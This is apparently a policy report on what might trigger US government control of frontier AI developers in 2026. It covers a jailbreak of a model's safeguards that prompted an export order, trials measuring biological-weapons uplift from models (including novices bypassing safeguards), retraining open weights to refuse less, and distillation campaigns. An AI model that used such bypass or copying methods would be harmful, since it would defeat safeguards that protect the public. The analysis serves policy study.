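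CAISI ran the government's tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI then scheduled the broad release for July 9, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

If the officials' account of June 12 is right, both companies first received a request. OpenAI agreed and waited about two weeks before its broad launch, while Anthropic received an order after it declined.

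### Is this a licensing system?

The day after the shutdown, an administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Government approval before sale is close to a licensing system. The administration still formally calls its review program voluntary, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes, and the June 2 executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

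Until late June, it was unclear whether the order was aimed at Anthropic alone. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from the request to OpenAI that it was not.

Many critics of the arrangement accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, and Anthropic itself wants a law that gives the government this power. What these critics object to is unpublished rules. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that even the administration does not know which safety standards it would accept. The Center for American Progress worries about favoritism, such as officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or holding back a rival of a company in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but secret criteria would make it hard to find out.

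The arrangement also divides Trump's allies. David Sacks defended the order against Anthropic in June. Two weeks later, after the request to OpenAI, he warned that restricting access to the best American models would put the country's strategy at risk (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

The events of June seem to show that the government has something closer to a veto than a licensing system. It can stop the release of a model it fears, but whether every new model now needs permission depends on the secret August framework.

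### A real security alarm

Officials were worried about Mythos before Amazon found anything. A few weeks earlier, they had approved a list of 111 organizations that Anthropic planned to add to Project Glasswing, but the company then disclosed about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off its access, but Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration threatened export controls over this. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cautions that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Washington Post, which reported on the dispute.

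Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, told him on June 11 that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, in an exercise the agency had authorized. No agency has confirmed this, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems*. If true, it would explain why officials feared the underlying model, but it would not show that Fable 5's safeguards had failed to contain that ability.

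Anthropic also caused some of the alarm. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher who argued that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it.

But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. TechSpot reports that there was no advance briefing. If the company's version is right, the government cleared the model and then banned it within days, so either different offices disagreed or the Amazon report changed officials' minds.

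### A misunderstanding of a narrow flaw

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The company tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong.

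Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results, but outside experts reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, considered the findings valid but saw no unique capabilities. Sacks replied that a jailbreak that let someone operate a cyber weapon was plainly serious. The government has not published evidence that this jailbreak let anyone do so.

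The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of the flaw itself better than the officials' view, but the officials' fear was not necessarily irrational. According to CyberScoop, the report convinced them that jailbreaks unlocking Fable 5's more dangerous abilities would soon follow, and a harmless bypass can be a reasonable sign that a harmful one exists.

### Leverage in a feud

The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. An administration official told Axios that people who had wanted to give Anthropic another chance now felt betrayed. White House officials deny that the order was linked to the Pentagon dispute and say they had been trying to repair relations.

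The order banned all foreigners, and that breadth could suggest a pretext. A fear of Chinese and Russian intelligence does not explain well why it also cut off Britain and Canada. Transformer offers a better explanation, that officials wanted the model taken offline for everyone and used export law because it was available. An official had said that the model needed to stay locked down until the government's own systems were better defended.

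Other evidence counts against the idea that the order was a pretext. Officials restricted OpenAI's model within two weeks, although OpenAI's chief executive was on good terms with Trump. They also lifted the order on Anthropic's models once the company had dealt with the jailbreak. They had wanted export controls earlier, but apparently because of the telecommunications company rather than the Pentagon's contract.

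The three explanations are compatible. Officials probably already feared Mythos and distrusted the company that made it, so a modest finding was enough for them to act. The feud seems to explain the severity of the response better than the decision to respond. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be a change of attitude at Anthropic, which suggests that trust mattered as well as code. Whatever the motive was, Rasser points out that the government had no standard process for checking Amazon's claim before acting on it.

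### What forecasters can learn from it

Officials had known about Mythos's hacking ability since at least April. For two months they dealt with it informally, by reviewing Anthropic's list of users and asking Anthropic to cut off a company they distrusted. They issued the order after Anthropic had sold the same ability to the public with safeguards and there was a report that the safeguards had failed. None of the six forecasts compared earlier makes such a failure a main trigger. In *AI 2027*, officials take no action against a model with dangerous biological knowledge, apparently because it resists jailbreaks.

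That is a risky assumption, because Anthropic and many outside experts doubt that any current model can resist every jailbreak. Each public release of a very capable model could therefore set off this trigger again. The timing is hard to predict because it depends on who finds a bypass and whom they tell. If Jassy had not had a call with the White House that Thursday, Amazon's finding might have remained a routine exchange between engineers at the two companies.

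The government acted three days after the release and about one day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Forecasts that allow months for debate and legislation overestimate how long this kind of control takes. But an order to stop offering a product is much simpler than a takeover, so the case is weak evidence about how quickly officials could start running an AI company.

The reversal also came quickly, and the order's consequences help explain why. Rozenshtein noted at the time that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that European politicians were already calling for AI that Washington could not switch off. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed the dispute to end. Similar pressures would probably shorten other bans on popular models, unless the danger was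 much easier to demonstrate.

A forecast should therefore specify whether control that lasts 18 days counts. The same models were on sale in May and July, so someone who compared only those months could miss the order. But by July Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its models, and Lutnick could reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke that promise.

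## Findings that models help with biological or chemical weapons

The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 over fears about hacking. By then, Anthropic had also decided to treat the underlying model as able to help people with a basic science education make known biological or chemical weapons. The company responded with its own safeguards, and there is no public sign that any agency took control of a model because it could help make such weapons.

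This is a little surprising, because dangerous AI is often compared to weapons of mass destruction. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) liken AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology and want states to protect model weights as they protect sensitive information about such weapons.

### How a test result could make a model secret

Testers have to ask a model detailed questions about weapons to find out whether it can help someone make one. If the model answers well, the test record is a partial set of instructions. The testers cannot publish it, and officials may classify it and limit later tests to people with security clearances. Eventually they may classify the model too, since anyone who has the weights can ask the same questions. The company would then need cleared staff and guarded buildings, which is the fourth level on the scale from testing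 access to ownership, and it could hardly sell the model to the public.

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person never saw a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On a literal reading, a bomb design that a model worked out by itself would be secret too, though no court has decided this. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the act as a precedent for classifying AI research. Biology has no equivalent law, and biologists publish most of their work because medicine depends on it.

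The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear-weapons agency, has tested AI models in secret since 2024, when it began examining Anthropic's. Anthropic staff without security clearances could not see the secrets they wanted to keep the model from revealing, so the agency gave them a list of warning signs that they were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, announced in August 2025, that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic kept selling the model while the tests stayed secret, so testing a model in secret does not require making the model itself secret.

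### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. The easiest evidence to gather comes from tests with expert-level questions. One, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the test in June 2026, compared with an expert average of 0.22. A high score shows that the model knows the answers, but not whether a beginner would ask the right questions or could carry out the advice.

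Controlled trials test more directly whether models help people with biological or chemical weapons. Researchers give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. Most trials use written tasks, such as a plan that experts grade. A few take place in a laboratory with harmless materials, but these cost far more and take months, so the models are out of date by the time the results appear. Every trial uses stand-ins because researchers can't recruit real terrorists.

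The result also depends on what people are assumed to have without the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines uplift as the gain over other publicly available research and tools. Anthropic compares its models with the tools people had in 2023, when AI was much weaker. If a free model already gives the same help as a new one, the new model can still be dangerous by Anthropic's measure but may add nothing by the framework's. An official would care more about the framework's measure when deciding whether to restrict one company's model, and more about Anthropic's when estimating the total danger from AI.

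### What the trials found

Early trials found that models helped little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that an OpenAI trial with 100 participants found at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4. The think tank RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a model and some without, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. That trial used models from the summer of 2023.

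*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave half of them the best models of the time, with the safety filters off, and gave the others only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that resemble producing a virus but do not involve a dangerous one. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the core tasks.

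People with models had a higher success rate than people without them at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks pooled together, the estimated benefit was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. So few people finished that, by a rough calculation, the main comparison could reliably have detected only a tripling or more of the success rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with models thought less of the models as the weeks went by.

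The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed, although the experts had no more than 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, which means many novices were not getting the best results the models could produce. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

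The two results are compatible. Answering a question about laboratory work takes knowledge, but doing the work also takes manual skill, which people usually learn by practice or from a colleague. The laboratory trial is the better guide to what a beginner could have done in 2025, though it is less reliable for late 2026 because the models have improved a great deal since.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote a complete laboratory protocol, and graders checked it for 18 errors, any of which would make it fail. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, against 6.6 with an older model, and did significantly better than people with only the internet. Nobody avoided all 18. No public trial seems to have tested whether models help experienced biologists do the laboratory work itself, although these biologists can catch a model's mistakes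 and may be the first people a model makes more dangerous.

Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise twice, in which biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. With the newer Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the specialists slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. The reversal is probably due to chance, since each exercise had only five or six teams. Both rounds suggest that the model made up for much of the missing expertise, but neither included a team without a model for comparison.

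Two other trials are too weak to support firm conclusions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new open-weight model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. This is a sensible comparison for deciding whether to release a model, but the typical participant scored zero with either one, so the task was too hard to reveal a difference between them.

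| Trial | Participants | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory work with and without a model | Too few people for a firm result |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work with models or only the internet | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer tasks with models or only the internet | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
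| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 28 PhD-level biologists | Written protocol with one of two models or only the internet | Fewer fatal errors with the newer model, but never none |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | 6 biologists, each with an AI expert | General biologists and specialists, all with the model | Two of three general teams beat every specialist team |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | 5 biologists, each with an AI expert | The same | Specialists slightly ahead |
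| Reflection AI | 20 people | Beam and Kimi K3 | Median score of zero with both |

### Thresholds crossed, and what followed

Leading companies decide in advance which abilities will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with backgrounds such as an undergraduate science degree make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can significantly help teams with expert support and moderate resources make new weapons far more destructive than COVID-19.

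Since 2025, companies have announced several times that a model had reached such a threshold or that they could not rule it out:

- In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues note that the company's own small trials, which found notable uplift, contributed to this decision.
- In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability. It called this a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.
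- In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview passed CB-1, and applied the safeguards anyway. It judged that the model did not pass CB-2.
- In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having passed CB-1. It again judged that the model had not passed CB-2, but with less confidence than before.
- In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may cross CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, that it does not cross CB-2.

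Each time, the company responded on its own. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used classifiers that block dangerous requests as they arrive, limited who could get exemptions, and tightened security against theft of the weights. Fable 5's filters cover much more than weapons. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions caused the service to switch to a less capable model.

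The companies wrote these thresholds, ran most of the tests, judged the results and chose the remedy. No outside body had to agree that a model had crossed a threshold, and crossing one created no duty to the government under the companies' policies. A company threshold therefore triggers company safeguards. It would lead to national-security control only if officials adopted it as their own, as they did for hacking when the June order required the NSA to set one.

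On September 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reported that the users included state-backed research groups. Research on dangerous organisms can also be defensive, so the disclosure does not prove that anyone was building a weapon. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objects that no law required the company to block the users, as it did. By early December the government had announced no new control over the models in response.

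### Why hacking moved governments first

Hacking tests give a clear result, but tests of biological and chemical ability often end in ratings from a panel of experts. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or simple web search. An official who wanted to restrict a model on that evidence would have to explain why the other two were right.

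The harm is also rarer and slower to appear. The software flaws that Mythos Preview found already existed, and banks could see that they were exposed. A biological attack might never come, and if it did, investigators might not learn that a model had helped. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that even if a trial showed a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Doubling a small chance of a pandemic could matter enormously, but officials would have no visible harm to cite this year.

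Some specialists think the fear is exaggerated. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue that discussion of unconventional weapons has become fantastical and that nightmare scenarios are distorting policy. The laboratory trial gives some support to this view about beginners, but it provides little evidence about trained, state-backed scientists like some of the users in Anthropic's September disclosure.

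Security agencies would also gain less from a model good at biology than from one good at hacking. The United States has renounced biological and chemical weapons, so its armed forces have no lawful use for a model that designs them. They do want vaccines, detectors and protective equipment, but an ordinary commercial model can help with those.

No single agency is responsible for the problem. *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense* (Mauroni, 2026), a commentary on rival claims to the job, gives as one example an agreement between a senior Pentagon official and the head of the National Institutes of Health to develop treatments, diagnostics and protective equipment together. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report, covers AI models, biological data, DNA orders, disease monitoring, the tracing of attacks and emergency response, which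 are handled by many offices. The Energy Department probably comes closest to the NSA's position, since it has classified laboratories, experience testing AI for nuclear risks, and its own biologists. Yet the June order gave it no power to designate models for biological danger.

Officials may also have judged the companies' safeguards good enough. This explanation fits the record about as well as neglect does, and the secrecy around government testing makes it hard to tell the two apart. OpenAI's ratings fit the idea that hacking ability arrived first. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

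### Design tools and open weights

Taking control of the frontier companies would miss part of the danger, because university groups build many of the specialized biological models and publish them openly. These models learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to design new molecules. Until recently, using them well took programming skill and biological training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that general AI agents can now do some of this design work by themselves, so a wider range of people can use the specialized models. Agents can also help remove the models' safeguards, and they let experts try many more designs.

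The distinction between general and specialized models is also fading. Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market on a test of designing RNA sequences, a skill with many medical uses. Anthropic describes the test as an early indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences, and says that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for that ability.

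A model's weights can't be kept secret once its developer has published them. Beam is a useful example because its developer, Reflection AI, tried to make it safe. The company reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over several kinds of harm. But those figures describe the model as released. Anyone with the weights, some skill and a modest budget can retrain a model to refuse less, and the company cannot watch for misuse on other people's computers.

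The White House's decision to exclude open-weight models from its testing program makes some sense if the aim is to keep American open models competitive with Chinese ones. But it is backwards as protection against biological weapons, because a test before release is the last chance to stop such a model from spreading.

The remaining two controls apply before and after a model is trained: a government can first limit access to the most dangerous biological data, and companies that make DNA can later check the orders they receive. Both appear in the Harvard report's chapter on prevention, and neither requires a security agency to run an AI company.

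### The argument over classifying results and models

Scientific secrecy has sometimes worked. In 1940 American physicists withheld a finding that graphite suited nuclear reactors, and German scientists, whose own measurements were wrong, turned to a scarcer material. Mark and Scher cite this history to argue that secrecy about AI research could keep dangerous methods from spreading. A classified laboratory could also test models against real weapons knowledge. Anthropic's uplift trials used biologists without such knowledge, and the most telling details could not be published anyway. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that the government be able to check claims about AI without relying on companies' assurances, and that it delay broad access to abilities that favor attackers.

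However, the most reassuring evidence, the 153-person trial, exists because the work was not classified. The trial needed models with their safety filters off, which a company could not have given to outside researchers if the models had been secret. Without the trial, people outside government would have had to judge the danger mainly from question tests, on which models beat most virologists. Classified testing would let officials correct a false alarm privately, but the public could not tell whether they had. It would also withhold information from people who defend against disease, such as vaccine developers and companies that sell DNA, who need to know what models can do but mostly lack security clearances.

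The government can already classify its own test results, but stopping a private researcher from publishing is much harder, because American courts presume that such a ban is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher say the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think model weights probably do not count as protected speech, so a rule against releasing weights would be more likely to survive in court, though Congress would first have to pass a law.

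Keeping the details of dangerous tests secret seems easy to justify, and companies already do it. Anthropic publishes its scores, rating scales and conclusions but not the scenarios that experts wrote with the model. Classifying the conclusions too would gain little, since knowing that a model helps doesn't tell anyone how to make a weapon. Classifying a whole model would do the most harm, because the same abilities help medical researchers. Any security benefit would last only until an open-weight model could do the same thing.

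## Theft of model weights and other espionage

Many forecasters expect a foreign government to steal the weights of the best American models, and espionage is among the triggers they name most often.

Forecasts name theft as a trigger partly because it can end a national lead at once. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process).

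Officials also have little room to interpret a theft by a foreign state as anything but a security matter, whereas they can treat a hospital break-in as an ordinary crime. A company can hire guards and engineers to defend against such a theft, but it can't check its employees against secret intelligence files or spy on the foreign service that is spying on it. The theft is therefore likely to get through interpretation, the third of the five steps to control. If it doesn't lead to control, the more likely reason is that no one detected it or that officials chose not to act.

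### Weights, research secrets and distillation

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model. The weights take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorized copy easier to notice or prevent. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak is known to have been carried out by a foreign state, and neither led the American government to take control of any AI model or developer.

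Research secrets are methods that make models better, such as a more efficient way to train them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, concludes that these secrets are much harder to contain than weights. A few lines of code or a short conversation can be enough to pass one on. A thief needs chips and data to use a secret, but can then apply it to every later model.

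Distillation means training one model on the answers of a more capable one. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a competitor does it covertly and on a large scale, against the terms of use. The competitor's model picks up some of the original's abilities, but the competitor never obtains the original weights, so the loss is partial and gradual.

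### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study grades AI developers by the strongest attacker they could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for an easy target.
- Level 3: organized criminal groups and disloyal insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable states.
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of those same states.

The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an attempt to turn Level 5 into detailed requirements, defines the level as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation, so reaching it does not guarantee protection.

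The companies' positions on this scale are not public, according to *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI. Anthropic has come closest to describing its position. The security standard it adopted with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop most criminals and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or a state program aimed specifically at the company. This standard is roughly Level 3 at best. Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their security in December 2026, but neither specified which attackers it should stop.

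Outsiders rate the labs' security less favorably. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarizes a July 2025 meeting of about fifty specialists, who thought that security at many labs was still closer to that of a university or startup than to that of a facility guarding sensitive national technology. More recently, the AI Futures Project has doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached the equivalent of Level 3. These are informed opinions rather than the results of inspections, but they are consistent with Anthropic's own standard, under which a determined state could probably break in.

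### From better security to government control

The argument that security needs will lead to government control starts from the value of the models. If a model is worth a top-priority operation by Chinese intelligence, its developer needs something like Level 5 security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting research secrets at the two highest levels could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, separated supply chains, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

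If only one company accepted such restrictions, it would fall behind its rivals. One former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone AI that this was probably why OpenAI's leaders neglected security, though he called it a guess. The government can solve the problem by imposing the same rules on everyone. It then decides who gets a clearance, and therefore who may work on the models. If it also supplies the buildings and the guards, it will have a say in many other decisions.

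The argument that theft would lead to national-security control is weakest where it moves from the government helping with security to the government controlling development. American arms makers have worked under clearances and secrecy rules for decades, and they still choose their own executives. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, calls for a national sprint to reach that level. The government could pay for this without deciding what the companies build.

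But arms makers sell mainly to governments, while an AI company has to keep its models online for the public, which limits how far it can isolate them. Strict security could force a company to choose between guarding its best model and selling it, and officials would want a say in that choice. On balance, the argument makes a good case for the fourth level of control (security staff and clearances inside companies) and a much weaker one for joint management or ownership.

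In forecasts where officials wait for a theft, they also act too late to prevent the harm they fear. If Level 5 security takes years to build, a government that begins after a theft can protect only later models. Gladstone wanted the work to start immediately for this reason.

### What the government did about distillation

No agency appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026. Most of the public accusations concern distillation. In February 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling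 Anthropic’s Fable*).

Washington responded in April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on April 22. The bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and list those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them. The next day, the White House blamed entities "principally based in China" in a memorandum quoted in AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). The administration promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with American companies. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, TechRadar reports. China's embassy had already denied the accusations.

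In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. He did not explain how the government knew. Because of the export order, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three and a half weeks by then, so the distillation could probably have influenced only the later stages of K3's training. Moonshot described K3 as weaker overall than Fable 5.

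The security agencies made their fullest statement in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. They recommend that American companies watch for suspicious use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with one another. The NSA did not ask for any power over the American companies, even though the campaigns had reached models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

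Congress and the Commerce Department did not give the security agencies such power either. A bipartisan bill in October would direct NIST, a civilian body, to write guidance on distillation (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). A Commerce rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for Chinese companies to use large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Washington think tank IAPS, had argued after the April measures that they fell short of the threat and that policy should address the link between distillation and access to chips.

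The companies' own defenses also seem to have helped slow distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of a new flagship model, and that a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation. This claim rests on one anonymous source, and developers miss deadlines for many reasons. Still, if companies can slow the copying themselves, officials have less reason to intervene.

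### Other thefts, handled as crimes

The government handled the clearest case of stolen research secrets through the courts. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took confidential AI technology to benefit Chinese companies. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026, but the conviction did not give any agency a new role at Google.

A break-in at Fireworks AI, an American startup that runs models for other businesses, came closer to a theft of weights. On November 10, 2026, the company disclosed that intruders had reached some customers' training data and incomplete model weights, according to 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026). Fireworks reported the break-in to law enforcement and hired a security firm. The intruders seem to have wanted money, since criminals can resell stolen access to AI models. Nobody has suggested that the weights belonged to a frontier model, so the case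 is weak evidence of how officials would respond to the theft of a frontier model's weights.

Restricted models raise a different problem, because an approved user may pass on access. The government's strongest known reaction was to threaten Anthropic with export controls over the South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos. It made no comparable threat against an American developer over distillation by six Chinese companies. Mythos's hacking ability probably explains part of the difference. Officials also felt that Anthropic had misled them about its list of users, whereas they saw the American companies in the distillation cases as victims.

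### Why a theft may not lead to control

A theft can trigger government control only if someone notices it. Specialists convened by the Federation of American Scientists worried that companies take a long time to discover intrusions and that some learn of them only from outsiders. Fireworks announced in early October that it had found no unauthorized access to customers' models. Intruders got in again later that month, and two weeks passed before the company disclosed that they had reached model weights.

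Companies can also keep breaches quiet. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussions in 2023, and the public learned of it from the press a year later. If an American spy discovers that a Chinese agency has a model's weights, the government may also stay silent, because an announcement could expose the spy. Officials might then privately demand better security, and outsiders would not know about the theft or the response.

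Attribution takes time too. By the agencies' account, DeepSeek's campaign began in late 2024 at the latest, almost two years before they described it publicly. They also write that DeepSeek had drawn on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The discrepancy may be only careless editing, and it does not cast much doubt on the campaign as a whole. But a skeptic could point to it, and a president who wanted to take over a company because of a theft would face far more scrutiny.

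Even when officials agree on the culprit, they may not act. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a government panel approved restrictions on sales to DeepSeek in 2025. The administration had still not imposed them by June 2026 because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. A theft is easier to classify as a security matter when the culprit is foreign, but diplomatic concerns can then delay the response.

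Taking over the company would not recover stolen weights, and the obvious remedy is to guard the next model better. Tighter security also follows the theft in *AI 2027*, much as stricter secrecy followed the Gouzenko affair. A theft is more likely to lead to government control of development indirectly, by causing the Chinese progress that then acts as the trigger. If the stolen weights let China catch up, leaders might decide that separate American companies could no longer win the race and merge them.

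### Are the labs already penetrated?

Gladstone claims that Chinese spies are almost certainly inside every leading American lab. This could mean that China has an informant or a compromised computer somewhere in each company, which is quite believable given the companies' size and the Google case. Or it could mean that China can take the best models whenever it likes. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that lab insiders, interviewed between 2022 and early 2024, said state-backed thieves regularly stole leading models' weights. One researcher passed on a joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying.

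The insiders are anonymous, though they may have known things that outsiders don't. The public incidents that Gladstone cites in support include phishing emails to OpenAI staff, the Google engineer and a stolen Microsoft security key. None of them is a theft of frontier weights. Gladstone acknowledges that most of the labs have improved their security somewhat since those interviews.

The distillation campaigns are evidence against the stronger claim. If Chinese developers could get the weights of Claude or GPT, they would have little need for thousands of fraudulent accounts, and better safeguards against those accounts would not delay their models. This evidence is not conclusive. It is weaker for Chinese intelligence agencies, which might have the weights but withhold them from companies because a commercial model built on them could reveal the theft.

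Even if espionage is constant, it has not led to a takeover. Gladstone argues that this is because the government knows little about what happens inside the labs. It quotes a former Pentagon technology official who believed that legislators would want to "shut this all down" if they knew how compromised one lab was. He meant moving the most sensitive work out of the companies.

That explanation has become less convincing. By September 2026 the NSA and FBI had publicly described years of copying from the leading American developers through distillation, and officials still left those developers in charge. This suggests that knowing about a continuing loss is not enough to make officials take over, though they might not tolerate a theft of weights, which is more serious than distillation.

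Constant espionage also doesn't force a decision at any particular moment. Western governments have complained about Chinese theft of technology for years, and they usually respond with measures such as prosecutions, sanctions and export controls, which don't require them to decide who should run an AI company. A takeover also might not stop the spying, since Soviet agents got into the Manhattan Project while the Army was running it.

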